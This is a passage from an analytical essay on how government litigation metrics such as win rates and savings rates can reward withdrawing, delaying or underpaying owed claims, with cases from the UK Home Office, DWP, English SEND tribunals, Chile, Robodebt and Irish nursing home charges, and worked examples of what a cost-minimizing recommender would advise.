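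The review's value to the people concerned depended on the decision that followed the withdrawal. If the Home Office recognized most of them as refugees or gave them the visas they had asked for, the review was good administration and spared them a hearing. If it refused many of them again, the review mostly delayed them. The win rate would be the same in both cases, and Bolt does not report how many of them succeeded.

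The department's instructions also favoured withdrawing over conceding. The Home Office's *Withdrawing decisions* (2020), as Bolt quotes it, told officers that conceding at the start of a hearing would not normally be appropriate, because they should withdraw a decision they could not sustain. Experienced officers could withdraw before a hearing on their own authority, but every concession needed approval from a senior caseworker or manager. When the Home Office concedes an appeal, it accepts that the tribunal should allow it, which lowers the win rate, whereas a withdrawn appeal is left out of the calculation. Nothing suggests that the department wrote the guidance for this reason, and withdrawing gives it time for security checks, but the guidance made withdrawing, which protects the win rate, easier than conceding.

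The inspection also shows that better advocacy can raise a win rate. Six presenting officers at the Birmingham office received one-to-one coaching, and their win rates rose by 3 to 28 percentage points over the rest of the year. The group was small, so some of the improvement may have been luck. Any real improvement came from what the officers did in court, since coaching could not change refusals that other officials had already made. A better advocate will defeat more unfounded appeals, but can also defeat refugees who were wrongly refused, especially those without a lawyer.

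Chance makes the win rates of individual officers hard to interpret. In a trial at the Leeds office, six officers spent slightly less time in court so that they could prepare better. One officer's win rate rose from 40% to 54%, while another's fell from 50% to 36%, and the office concluded that it could not attribute the changes to the trial. An officer who presents 100 evenly balanced cases will usually win between 40 and 60 of them by luck alone. A bonus for reaching 55% would therefore go to many officers of average ability, and a recommender that learned from the officers with the highest win rates would partly be learning from results that were due to luck.

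### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The Home Office's win rate has since recovered. The tribunal dismissed 60.5% of the asylum appeals it decided in 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice*. That is more than eight percentage points higher than in 2019-20.

The department's higher win rate is weak evidence that it now makes better decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that managers had emphasized the number of decisions at the expense of quality, and that no core decision-making unit was meeting its internal quality target. In a survey, 84% of decision-makers said that senior managers put quantity before quality. The win rate could have risen despite poor decisions, because the nationalities of the people appealing and the strength of their claims may have changed since 2020.

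Withdrawals may also account for part of the recovery. According to *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post on an immigration law newsletter, the tribunal decided only 49% of the asylum appeals that ended in July to September 2025, while one side or the other withdrew 37%. Of the appeals the tribunal decided, 39% succeeded.

Out of every 100 appeals that ended, the Home Office won about 30 and lost about 19, a win rate of 61% among those decided. Another 37 were withdrawn. If the Home Office was responsible for all 37 withdrawals and would have lost every one of those cases at a hearing, its win rate without the withdrawals would have been 30 in 86, or 35%. If it was responsible for half and would have lost those, the rate would have been about 44%. According to the newsletter, asylum seekers have little reason to withdraw, so the department probably accounts for a large share. But some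 people do leave the country or obtain permission to stay on other grounds, and the published statistics do not include reasons for withdrawals.

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that 29% of all immigration and asylum appeals that ended in April to June 2026 were withdrawn, up from 27% a year earlier. Asylum appeals took 72 weeks on average. Someone whose appeal ends in a withdrawal just before the hearing, and who is then refused again, may have to rejoin the queue. That queue is growing fast, because people lodged about 63,000 asylum appeals in 2025 and the tribunal decided 26,000, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026).

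One recent case shows how a late withdrawal can happen. A man known as HI, who feared mistreatment as a Palestinian in Israel, appealed against the refusal of his asylum claim and submitted three bundles of evidence. The Home Office did not review its decision when the tribunal's standard directions required it to. A senior caseworker and a presenting officer looked at the merits only on 11 March 2024, the day before the hearing, and concluded that he would probably win, according to *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a note by the barristers' chambers One Pump Court. They therefore had to withdraw the refusal, and he was to receive refugee status.

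A late review is enough to explain this withdrawal, even without a target. Officials had also accepted that HI should have refugee status. When he later brought a judicial review, the Upper Tribunal stated in *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) that what presenting officers tell appellants and the tribunal during an appeal binds the Home Secretary. A promise to grant status therefore gives an appellant such as HI much more protection than the withdrawal of a refusal alone.

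It is unclear whether presenting officers still have a win-rate target. The targets Tuckett describes concern output and quality, and they apply to the officials who make the first decision.

### The 80% measure for benefit decisions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits system, had a measure that raised similar worries. A claimant who disagrees with a decision normally has to ask the department to look at it again before she can appeal to a tribunal. This step is called mandatory reconsideration.

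In 2017, the DWP answered a freedom of information request about how it monitored these reconsiderations. *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration*, a discussion among welfare advisers, reproduces the answer. The two key measures the department listed were that staff should clear 90% of reconsiderations within the target time and that "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". In 2016/17, staff cleared 70.2% in time and upheld 87.5% of the original decisions.

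Many people read the second measure as an instruction to reject four requests in five. Sir Henry Brooke, a retired judge, called it an outrageous interference with the rule of law (The Independent, *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%*, 2017). Reviewers required to confirm a set share of decisions would have to turn down some people whatever the evidence showed. Some advisers thought this would be unlawful, because an official with discretion must consider each case on its merits.

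The DWP denied that it had ever set such a target. *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration* also records a second answer, in which the DWP said that the 80% indicated the quality of the original decisions and that the staff who reconsidered them had no target for how many to uphold. Newton (2017), the responsible minister, repeated the denial to Parliament in *Social Security Benefits*. She said that the department used the figure to find areas where first decisions might be poor, but would check quality in other ways because the figure had caused anxiety and confusion. The chair of the parliamentary committee that had pressed for the change still welcomed the end of the "target".

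The department's explanation is plausible. One adviser in the discussion had argued, before the DWP did, that if a fair reviewer confirms at least 80% of disputed decisions, the first decision-makers are probably doing a reasonable job. An 80% minimum would also have put little pressure on reviewers, since a DWP director had told a parliamentary committee in 2015 that they were upholding about 85%. But the first answer described the 80% as a measure of reconsideration performance, and a reviewer who had seen only that wording could easily have taken it as an instruction.

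Even as an indicator of quality, the measure is flawed because the DWP was checking its own work. A win rate in court does not have this flaw, because a court is independent of the body whose decision it reviews. Suppose that 10% of the disputed decisions in one office are wrong and the reviewers correct them all. In another office, half are wrong and the reviewers correct a fifth of those. Both offices uphold 90% of their decisions, so the measure would flag neither, although 40 in every 100 people who asked the second office for a reconsideration would still have a wrong decision.

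Time pressure could make the second situation more likely. The DWP was missing its speed target by almost 20 points, and confirming a decision may take less work than changing it. A Home Office presenting officer who moved to reviewing decisions during the pandemic told Bolt's inspectors how complicated it was to withdraw a decision rather than uphold it. If the same was true at the DWP, the speed target could have raised the share of decisions upheld without anyone aiming for 80%.

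Tribunals offer an outside check, but only for people who appeal. At about that time, 18% of disputes over the personal independence payment (PIP), a disability benefit, succeeded at reconsideration, while 65% of those that reached a tribunal did. (The DWP told The Independent that the 80% measure did not apply to PIP.) People with stronger claims may be more likely to appeal, and appellants often bring new evidence, so the gap does not prove that the reviewers were careless. Across all benefits, there were only 34% as many appeals as reconsiderations in 2016/17. Since 87.5% of decisions were upheld at reconsideration, roughly half the people who asked for one must have got no change and not appealed.

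### When losing is informative

Public bodies have good reason to track their win rates. One that keeps losing the same kind of case is probably making the same mistake each time, and the people who manage its decisions should want to know. An agency that stopped counting its losses could refuse valid claims for years without noticing.

This has worked at the Home Office. Its family and human rights unit had a very low win rate in appeals by people whose child might qualify for British citizenship. Appeals managers raised this with the unit, and its decision-makers changed their approach. The win rate for family and human rights cases rose from 35% in July 2018 to 50% a year later, and averaged about 55% by the end of 2019, according to Bolt. Coaching for officers and changes in policy may have contributed. But the department seems to have traced its losses to the decisions that caused them,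 so some families probably received the right decision without having to appeal.

This depends on the people who made the decisions hearing about the losses. Only 9 of the 111 presenting officers who answered Bolt's questionnaire thought the arrangements for passing on lessons were effective. Five years later, Tuckett found no regular feedback from tribunal hearings to the asylum teams about the quality of the decisions under appeal. An official who never hears that a judge overturned her refusal will probably refuse the next similar claim too.

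Whether a public body learns from losing cases also depends on someone being willing to act. The DWP was losing 65% of PIP hearings in 2017, and in April to June 2026 it lost 67%, according to the Ministry of Justice. These hearings are a small and unusual sample of PIP decisions, so the figures do not mean that two-thirds of all refusals are wrong. Still, a department that is losing two hearings in three after nine years has good reason to ask what the tribunal sees that its staff do not. If the usual answer is new medical evidence, the department could try to get that evidence before it refuses the claim.

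As with forecasts, a loss is stronger evidence about legality than a win. In the invented caseload, a manager who saw the 10% win rate for type A would check those files, but nobody would think to check type B, where the rate is 70%. Watching for losses would therefore help only half of the people with owed claims.

Managers can still learn from a high win rate if the agency has little control over which cases are counted. The agency could pick 200 refusals at random when claimants first appeal, follow each case to its end, and record separately whether it won, conceded, withdrew and paid, or withdrew and refused again. A late withdrawal would then no longer remove a case from the count. The agency would still learn nothing about people who never appealed, and it would still count it as a success when it won because a claimant brought the wrong papers.

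Win rates are most useful when nobody's pay or promotion depends on them. A manager who wants to understand a 35% win rate will read the lost cases. If the manager has to reach 60% by March, withdrawing the next batch of similar cases can raise the rate sooner.

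## What happens when the objective is to save money

Spending is harder to manipulate than a win rate. The agency in the invented caseload can keep a case out of the statistics by withdrawing its refusal, but if it later pays the claimant, the payment still appears in its accounts. A recommender that minimizes cost therefore has to account for every appeal, including those that end without a ruling, and its advice depends heavily on how often claimants give up.

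### The cheapest policy for the invented caseload

The expected cost of contesting an appeal is still s(pV + K), where s is the probability that the claimant persists, pV is the expected award and K is the cost of the hearing. Conceding always costs £10,000.

| Type | Is the claim owed? | Calculation | Expected cost of contesting | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 100% × (£9,000 + £2,000) | £11,000 | Concede |
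| B | Yes | 30% × (£3,000 + £2,000) | £1,500 | Contest |
| C | No | 80% × (£1,000 + £2,000) | £2,400 | Contest |
| D | The law is unsettled | 100% × (£5,000 + £2,000) | £7,000 | Contest |

If the agency takes the cheaper course on each claim, it pays the claimants it owes if they have lawyers and contests their claims if they do not. This costs £487,000 in total, compared with £742,000 for conceding every owed claim and contesting the rest.

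The £255,000 difference comes entirely from type B. Of those 30 claimants, 21 give up, and the tribunal wrongly rejects about six of the nine who carry on. About 27 people therefore do not receive a total of £273,000 they are legally entitled to, and the agency spends £18,000 on the hearings.

For Type A claimants, contesting is only slightly more expensive than the cheapest policy. If one in ten of them gave up, contesting would cost £9,900 per appeal and become the cheapest policy, even though the agency expects to win only one in ten of their hearings.

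The formula also gives the agency a financial incentive to discourage claimants. When the agency contests an appeal, it saves pV + K if the claimant gives up. That is £3,000 for type C, £5,000 for type B and £11,000 for type A, so the agency saves most when people with strong claims give up. A recommender that only chooses between contesting, settling and conceding cannot exploit this. Managers could, for example by leaving a confusing letter unchanged. Software that chose the wording and timing of letters might also learn to discourage claimants without anyone intending it.

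### Chile's savings rate

Chile's State Defence Council, which represents the state in court, reports a savings rate, the share of the money claimed that the state avoids paying. It is the first indicator in Consejo de Defensa del Estado's *Indicadores de Desempeño Año 2026*, which gives this formula:

savings rate = (amount avoided / amount claimed) × 100

Chile's Consejo de Defensa del Estado tracks the share of the money claimed from the state that the state does not end up having to pay. The measure covers civil suits against the state that ended during the year, including those that settled. According to the Consejo's *Indicadores Estratégicos de Desempeño Año 2025*, the rate was 91% in 2022, 86% in 2023 and 82% in 2024. The target for both 2025 and 2026 is 84%.

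The savings rate includes settlements, so the council cannot improve it just by keeping bad cases away from a judge. But the rate also depends on how much people ask for. Suppose the state owes a woman 10 million pesos. If she asks for exactly that and the state pays, the savings rate for her case is 0%. If she asks for 100 million and a court awards her 10 million, the rate is 90%, although she receives the same sum.

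Large claims can greatly affect the council's savings rate, as they did in 2018. The Consejo de Defensa del Estado's *Resultados Indicadores de Gestión 2018* reports that the state avoided paying 96% of the 589 billion pesos claimed, against a target of 93%. The council attributed this to compensation suits in which claimants sought very large sums, including 90 billion pesos in one Temuco case, and the state paid nothing. The state paid nothing in 129 compensation suits, which saved it about 276 billion pesos. Without them, its savings rate would have been 92%, below the target. The state may have been right to resist all those claims, but the size of the saving reflects how much the claimants asked for. The result looks less impressive when measured by the number of cases, because claimants received at least some money in 39% of the 1,298 suits.

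Paying an owed claim lowers the rate. Suppose claims so far this year total 100 million pesos and the state has avoided paying 84 million, which puts the council exactly on its 84% target. One more claimant asks for the 10 million that the state owes her. If the state pays, the rate falls to 76%. If it defeats her claim, the rate rises to 85%. A settlement would raise the rate only if it paid her less than 16% of what she asked for, so a lawyer with a target to meet has a reason to turn down a fair compromise.

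The formula also leaves out the cost of litigation, which makes it a poor guide even for an agency that cares only about money. In the invented caseload, with abandoned appeals counted as money avoided, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Total cost | Savings rate | Owed claims left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest everything | £517,000 | 63% | 30 |
| Concede A, contest the rest | £487,000 | 60% | 27 |
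| Concede A and B, contest C and D | £742,000 | 33% | 0 |
| Concede everything | £1,000,000 | 0% | 0 |

A recommender tuned to the savings rate would contest all 100 appeals. The agency would then spend £60,000 on type A hearings to avoid paying £30,000 that it owes.

The council also has a win-rate target for civil cases that are not about money. These include constitutional protection claims, suits to annul unlawful official acts and other challenges to the state's administrative power. The council won 76% of them in 2024, and its target is 80%. (The note that defines a "favourable" judgment seems to describe an unfavourable one, presumably because of a drafting mistake.)

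In 2018, the council reached 86% on a similar indicator, against a target of 92%. It explained that many public employees had brought constitutional claims after losing their jobs early, and that the courts had upheld most of the claims and ordered the state to reinstate the employees. Ministries could have learned from those rulings that they were dismissing people unlawfully, but the council's results counted the rulings only as losses. The council's official mission includes protecting the legal order, and losing such cases may protect it better than winning them.

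The Consejo de Defensa del Estado plans to use AI and data analysis to manage its knowledge better and prioritize high-impact cases, according to its *Balance de Gestión Integral* (2025). It has not said it will tune any system to the savings rate, although the rate would be a ready-made objective.

### Savings that a later government pays for

A study for the Inter-American Development Bank, by Grafe and Strazza (2014), in *¿Es efectiva la defensa jurídica del Estado?*, recommended reporting the savings rate alongside the win rate. A win rate gives a tiny claim the same weight as an enormous one, and a few lawsuits usually account for most of the money. The study found usable figures for only four countries:

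| Country | Win rate | Savings rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41% (2010) | 46% (2010) |
| Chile | 82% (2009) | 85% (2010) |
| Colombia | 27% (2011) | Not available |
| Costa Rica | Not available | 91% (2011) |

The win rate here counts only judgments that cost the state nothing, and Colombia's figure covers only its 20 largest public bodies. The table does not show which country has the best lawyers. Chile's high figures may reflect a good defence, but Chile may also have faced weaker or more inflated claims than Brazil did.

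The study also describes how officials sometimes carry on with lawsuits they know they will probably lose, because this postpones the payment. In Colombia, cases took 8.5 years on average, so a later government would often have to pay. By then, interest and late-payment charges could have doubled the cost. Under an objective based on this year's spending, the delay would count as a saving of the whole sum, while under one that covered ten years it would usually count as a loss.

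Claimants who cannot wait for payment may sell their claims. Grafe and Strazza report that some countries have a market in claims against the state, where buyers pay the claimant a discounted price. The state then saves nothing by delaying, and the person it owed receives only part of the money.

### English councils that lose 99% of hearings

An English council with responsibility for education decides what support a child with special educational needs will receive and sets this out in a legally binding education, health and care plan. Parents can appeal to a tribunal if the council refuses to assess their child or if they disagree with the plan.

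Families lodged 25,000 of these appeals in the 2024/25 academic year, 18% more than the year before. The tribunal decided 14,000 appeals and found for the family in 99% of them, according to the Ministry of Justice. Benefit claimants, by comparison, won 58% of their hearings in July to September 2025. Special Needs Jungle, a website for parents, calculated that councils lost 88% of appeals in the first years after a 2014 reform.

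The 99% figure somewhat overstates the councils' defeats, because an appeal counts as a win for the family if it succeeds on most of the points in dispute. The ministry also analysed 730 rulings about which school a child should attend. In the roughly 550 where it could classify the result, the parents got the school they wanted 70% of the time and the council got its choice 17% of the time. Some of these disputes are reasonable, since the law allows a council to object that a school would be an inefficient use of resources. But in nearly a quarter of the 730 rulings, the council agreed with the parents at the hearing, after both sides had prepared to contest the case.

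Councils won only 1.7% of special educational needs hearings in 2022-23, so a win-rate target would have stopped most of them. A later opinion column in the Law Gazette suggests a financial reason why a council might contest them anyway. The columnist's daughter attends a special school that costs about as much as Eton. If a council spends £10,000 on legal fees and delays such a place by a year, it is still "up" financially because it avoids a year of school fees.

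The cost formula misses this because it treats the award as fixed. A benefits agency that loses an appeal usually has to pay arrears, so it gains little from delay. A tribunal can order a school place for the future but cannot give a child back the year she missed. If the support would add E to the council's costs each year, the appeal delays it by T years, and the council spends F on the appeal, then:

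saving from delay = E × T − F

The council can save money by contesting an appeal even if it is certain to lose. LBC estimates that councils spent more than £150 million on the latest year's 25,000 appeals, or about £6,000 each. Dyson (2026), in *Tribunal tests ‘one-touch’ to ease SEND backlog*, reports waits of up to 18 months for a hearing. At £6,000 per appeal, an 18-month delay saves money whenever the support would cost more than £4,000 a year. For a place that costs an extra £30,000 a year, it saves £39,000.

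The legal costs are uncertain. *EHCP tribunals* (Peirson-Hagger, 2025) gives a similar estimate of £153 million for 2023-24, but the government does not systematically collect councils' costs, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs*. The answer refers to University of Warwick research in which a sample of councils estimated the cost of hypothetical cases. They put a medium-complexity appeal that ended without mediation or a hearing at £4,331.

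Delay probably saves less than this calculation suggests, because the council may have to pay for other teaching in the meantime, and a child who goes without help may need more of it later. The charity Pro Bono Economics warned that waiting could harm children's development and mental health (Local Government Lawyer, *Councils accused of “wasting” £60m in a year on tribunal battles*). It also found that the hearings councils lost in 2021-22 cost the public £59.8 million, including £13.6 million for the courts. The education department also helps fund the tribunal, and paid £13.471 million in 2024/25 (Gould, 2025, *Special Educational Needs*). A recommender that minimized the council's own spending would leave out these costs and whatever the families spend.

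Contesting saves even more money when refusals that nobody appeals last for years. A spokesperson for IPSEA, a charity that gives families free legal help, argued in an article carried by Magzter that councils must calculate "at some level" that losing appeals costs less than giving every child what the law requires, because most families do not or cannot appeal. Suppose a council wrongly refuses support worth £6,000 a year to 100 children. Twenty families appeal, and all of them win after a year, at a cost to the council of £6,000 each. The council spends £120,000 on the appeals, but it avoids £600,000 of support in the first year and £480,000 in each year after that.

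The families who appeal are probably better off than those who don't. In 2024, the appeal rate was 4.3% in the south-east of England and 2.0% in the north-west, according to BERA, an educational research association, which links such differences to deprivation. Most councils said that appeals were more likely to come from affluent families, according to *SEND review needs to tackle huge rise in tribunal hearings* from the Local Government Association, which represents councils. If a recommender had addresses in its data, it could use them to estimate how likely each family is to appeal. The cheapest policy might then be to give a child in a rich suburb the support she needs and to contest the same claim from a child in a poor town.

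None of this proves that councils deliberately refuse support to save money, because the charity inferred the motive from the results. The head of an association of council lawyers told the Law Gazette columnist that education departments may be taking more of the lead in these cases than they should. A council that fights without asking its lawyers may not know how weak its case is. The councils' representatives blame rising demand and inadequate funding. These explanations are compatible. An official short of money can put off each expensive plan until a tribunal orders it without calculating what the delay saves, but a recommender tuned to minimize the council's costs would calculate that saving for every child.

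Faster hearings would reduce the reward for delay. Since 17 August 2026, the tribunal has been testing a new procedure for disputes over school placements, about a third of its cases. It used to give these cases a provisional hearing date automatically, whether or not they were ready, and has stopped doing so. If appeals took six months instead of 18, delay would save a council money overall only if the support cost more than £12,000 a year. The experts Dyson quotes doubt that a new procedure will solve the main problem, which is that councils defend too many "indefensible" cases.

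### Small offers before a hearing

An agency can also save money by offering claimants part of what it owes them, and it saves more if it makes the offers late. Suppose the agency in the invented caseload offers all 30 type B claimants £1,500 each soon after they appeal, which is the most that the cost formula justifies. The 21 who would otherwise have dropped their appeals accept. The nine who intend to carry on refuse, because a hearing is worth £3,000 to them on average. The agency therefore pays £31,500 and avoids no hearings.

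If it waits until the week before the hearings, only those nine people are left. Each hearing would now cost the agency £5,000 on average, so an offer of £4,000 saves it £1,000. The claimant also does better than she could expect at the tribunal. But she is legally entitled to £10,000, and if all nine accept, nobody of type B receives the full amount.

A claimant who knew this might still take the £4,000, and given her chances, she could be right to. But it is hard to judge that if she has to answer on the telephone before she can speak to an adviser. If the agency accepts that it owes her at least £4,000, it could pay that immediately and let the tribunal decide the rest.

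Chile's system for claims against public hospitals shows a similar discount in practice. Patients who say that a public hospital harmed them must go through mediation with the State Defence Council before they can sue. In 2018, 277 of 1,274 mediations ended in an agreement, which might involve money, treatment or just an apology. The council says that agreed payments are generally lower than what a court might order, and that claimants want a quick solution without an expensive lawsuit.

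The council's indicator measures only the share of mediations that end in agreement, so it does not show how much of that discount reflects doubt about the claims and how much reflects the patients' need for a quick answer.

### Paying claims that are not owed

A cost-minimizing agency will sometimes pay people to whom it owes nothing. In the invented caseload it contests type C, but only because £10,000 is a lot compared with the cost of a hearing. Suppose that each appeal is for £1,500 and everything else stays the same:

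| Type | Is the claim owed? | Expected cost of contesting | Cost of conceding | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | £735 | £1,500 | Contest |
| C | No | £1,720 | £1,500 | Concede |

The agency now pays unfounded claims (type C) and contests claims it owes (type B). It expects to lose a larger share of type B hearings than of type C hearings, but so few type B claimants reach a hearing that contesting their claims still costs less than paying them.

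A small rise in claims could also cancel the saving from paying type C. Conceding 100 such claims costs £22,000 less than contesting them. If the news spreads and attracts 15 more people with unfounded claims, paying them costs £22,500, which is more than the saving. A recommender that treats each case separately would miss this effect. The Australian and IRS rules against settling unfounded claims for their nuisance value would prevent the mistake, though some hearings would then cost more than the sum in dispute.

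### The taxpayer's case for counting cost

Ignoring cost would be a mistake too. Contesting type C at the original £10,000 saves the agency £228,000 that it does not owe and can spend on people who are entitled to it. The sums in real litigation can threaten a country's finances. Grafe and Strazza report that the Colombian state's potential liabilities from lawsuits in 2010 came to 18.4% of GDP.

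They also argue that a state known for winning will deter opportunists, who would otherwise sue because they have little to lose. It can also settle on better terms, since claimants who expect to lose in court will accept less. This is a reasonable argument for defending firmly against unfounded claims. But the same reputation deters anyone who is afraid of losing, and type B claimants have more reason to be afraid than people with equally strong claims who have a lawyer.

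Attention to cost can also help claimants. An agency that counted the cost of preparing for hearings would have a reason to concede type A appeals and pay quickly, while one that looked only at the merits might take months to do so. A cost-conscious agency could also take one of the ten type D appeals to a court whose ruling would bind the other nine, and put those on hold. If this test case cost no more than an ordinary hearing, the agency would save £18,000, and all ten claimants would get the same answer.

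The problem arises when the agency counts an unpaid debt as a saving. The legislature budgeted the money to pay claims that are owed, so paying them is not a loss, whereas spending on hearings and on people who are not entitled is. If the agency counted only those losses, conceding types A and B would become the cheapest course, and contesting type C would still be cheaper than conceding it. To count this way, someone would first have to decide which claims are owed.

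## Conceding single cases to avoid a ruling

A cost-conscious agency in the invented caseload would take one of the ten type D appeals to a binding ruling, because that ruling would also decide the other nine. But if 20,000 more people had the same claim and had never appealed, a ruling against the agency could cost it millions. It could avoid most of that cost by paying the few people who sue, before a court rules.

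### Repeat players

Galanter (1974), in *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "one-shotters", who seldom go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. A benefits agency is a repeat player, while a claimant is usually close to a one-shotter because she can rarely afford to fight the agency more than once, even if she depends on it every month.

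The claimant wants her money, but the agency also cares about the rule that the court will apply to the next claimant. Galanter therefore expected repeat players, such as the agency, to settle cases likely to produce a bad rule for them and to fight or appeal those likely to produce a good one. One-shotters, such as the claimant, would accept the settlements because they would gain little from a precedent they would never use. Over time, the precedents would come to favour repeat players, even if every judge was impartial.

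He took an example from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a statute requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its future conduct. It could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they did not, so the courts mostly heard cases that suited the manufacturers.

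Galanter called his ideas conjectures and acknowledged that few disputes are about what the rule is, and that a settlement can work rather like a precedent if the claimants' lawyers tell each other about it. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* reports that a large body of research has since confirmed the relative success of repeat players. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, was not convinced that playing repeatedly caused this success. Big organizations may win because they have more money or better cases. In Ireland, the strategy does not have to be inferred from win rates because officials wrote it down.

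### What avoiding a precedent is worth

The gain from settling a case before judgment is:

value of avoiding a precedent = fall in the chance of an adverse ruling × cost of applying that ruling to everyone affected

Suppose an agency has used an unlawful formula to underpay 20,000 people by £1,500 each. If a court ruled against the formula, repaying all of them would cost £30 million. Two of these people sue. One has a good lawyer and a 70% chance of winning. The other has no lawyer and a 10% chance, because she has not noticed what is wrong with the formula. The first case to reach judgment will decide for everyone whether the formula is lawful.

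If the agency settles, somebody else may still raise the point. The agency thinks there is a 40% chance that a later claimant with a good lawyer will refuse every offer, and she too would have a 70% chance of winning. That leaves a 28% chance of an adverse ruling.

| | Claimant with a lawyer | Claimant without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an adverse ruling if the agency fights her to judgment | 70% | 10% |
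| Chance of an adverse ruling if it settles with her | 28% | 28% |
| Value of settling | £12.6 million | −£5.4 million |

The agency should pay the first claimant quickly and in full. It could add £50,000 for her silence and still save a lot of money. It should fight the second claimant, although it owes her the same amount, because her defeat would protect the formula.

A disagreement about the odds of winning would not prevent the first settlement. Ordinarily, the two sides settle if the gap between their estimates of the claim's value is smaller than their combined legal costs. The agency can now add £12.6 million to those costs, which is far more than any gap over a £1,500 claim. The case will reach judgment only if the claimant wants something besides money.

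If ten people with good lawyers sue each year and the agency pays each of them the full £1,500, it spends £15,000 a year on their claims. Each payment is correct, cheap and quicker than a hearing. After ten years the agency has paid a total of £150,000 to 100 people, and it still owes almost £30 million to the other 19,900.

### Robodebt

Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although her benefits depended on what she earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If she had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the scheme could treat her as overpaid.

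In November 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, Australia's Department of Social Services received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the legal magazine LSJ, the royal commission into Robodebt found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme.

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The royal commission found at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled that averaging was the wrong way to calculate all or part of a debt, according to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

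A department can appeal a tribunal decision it thinks is legally wrong, or change its practice if it accepts the decision. Human Services left the 2017 decisions of Terry Carney, a tribunal member and law professor, unchallenged but kept averaging incomes. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission found that the lack of appeals had shielded Social Services from bad publicity about the number of such decisions.

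That finding describes the effect of not appealing, but the reason for not appealing could have been innocent. An appeal over a $2,000 debt can easily cost more than the debt, and a recommender that compared those two sums would have advised against nearly every such appeal. However, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light, and the cost of appealing can't explain that.

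A few people went to the Federal Court, where a judgment would have been harder to ignore. The government recalculated the debt of one, a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, to zero. Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, a parliamentary speech on a Labor MP's website, states that the same thing happened on 76 other occasions when people went to court. The speech is partisan, but it quotes legal advice from March 2019 warning the government that relying solely on averaged data carried wider legal risks.

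Deanna Amato, a local government worker, learned of her $2,754 debt when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, the welfare agency Centrelink recalculated the debt at $1.48 and returned more than $1,700, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). An opposition politician quoted in InnovationAus' *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* accused the government of trying to keep the legality of the Robodebt scheme out of court. Amato's lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid continued the case despite the refund.

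On 25 November 2019, the government admitted to the court that Amato's averaged debt, the 10% penalty on it and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. It also agreed to pay her $92 in interest. Victoria Legal Aid says the judge made the orders with both sides' consent, so there was no full hearing. According to Carney (2019), the government conceded every point just before the trial.

The scheme began in 2015 and continued for nearly two years or more after Carney's decisions. The New Daily (2025) puts the unlawful debts at $1.76 billion, of which the government collected at least $751 million. It took that money from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government has since had to refund or cancel the debts and pay compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists about $112 million distributed in 2022 and another $475 million that the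 Federal Court approved in June 2026. This compensation equals more than three-quarters of the $751 million.

A ten-year budget that included the possible cost of being caught might have led officials to stop Robodebt in 2017. But to the officials handling Amato's file in 2019, wiping her debt must have looked like the cheapest option. Doing so even resembled compliance with Australia's model litigant duty to pay legitimate claims without litigation.

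The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments have a system for alerting their senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions that reach important conclusions of law. Publication would help people who had not appealed, because their lawyers could at least find out that others had won.

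### Ireland's nursing home charges

Until 2005, Irish people with medical cards, which entitle the holder to free public health care, had a legal right to free nursing home care. Health boards charged many of them anyway. The state later refunded charges in public homes, at a cost of more than €450 million according to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). It did not refund people who had paid for a private home, even if they did so because there was no public bed. No court had ruled on whether the Health Act 1970 required the boards to cover these people's costs.

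Hundreds of people sued the Irish state between 2005 and 2013. Irish Legal News' *Attorney General* reports that officials warned the government in 2010 that losing a test case could cost more than €7 billion. The state's practice was to fight the claims but settle confidentially if a court might order discovery, the disclosure of its internal documents to the other side.

The Irish Times' *Legal strategy on nursing home claims continued after Harris McEntee review* (2023) describes one such case. Joseph Conroy's mother spent almost nine years in nursing home care before she died in 2004, and he sued for nearly €120,000 in fees, plus interest. In May 2017, seven years into the lawsuit, a health department official told the state's lawyers that discovery "should be avoided in all long-stay cases". The official said disclosure or a hearing was "too risky to be seriously contemplated", so the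 lawyers should settle quickly, on unpalatable terms if necessary.

The official authorized them to pay up to €64,000, the most the department's 60% limit allowed. Sixty per cent of €120,000 is €72,000, so the department presumably valued the claim a little lower than Conroy did. The cap limited what each claimant could get, and the timing kept the documents private. A recommender given only the Conroy file could have justified the offer as a reasonable compromise on an old and uncertain claim.

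Shane Corr, the whistleblower who made the strategy public, asked why the state had settled if its legal position was sound. The formula suggests that even a government almost certain to win would have settled, because removing a 1% chance of losing €7 billion is worth €70 million, enough for more than a thousand settlements at the Conroy limit. The settlements are therefore poor evidence of whether the claims were good.

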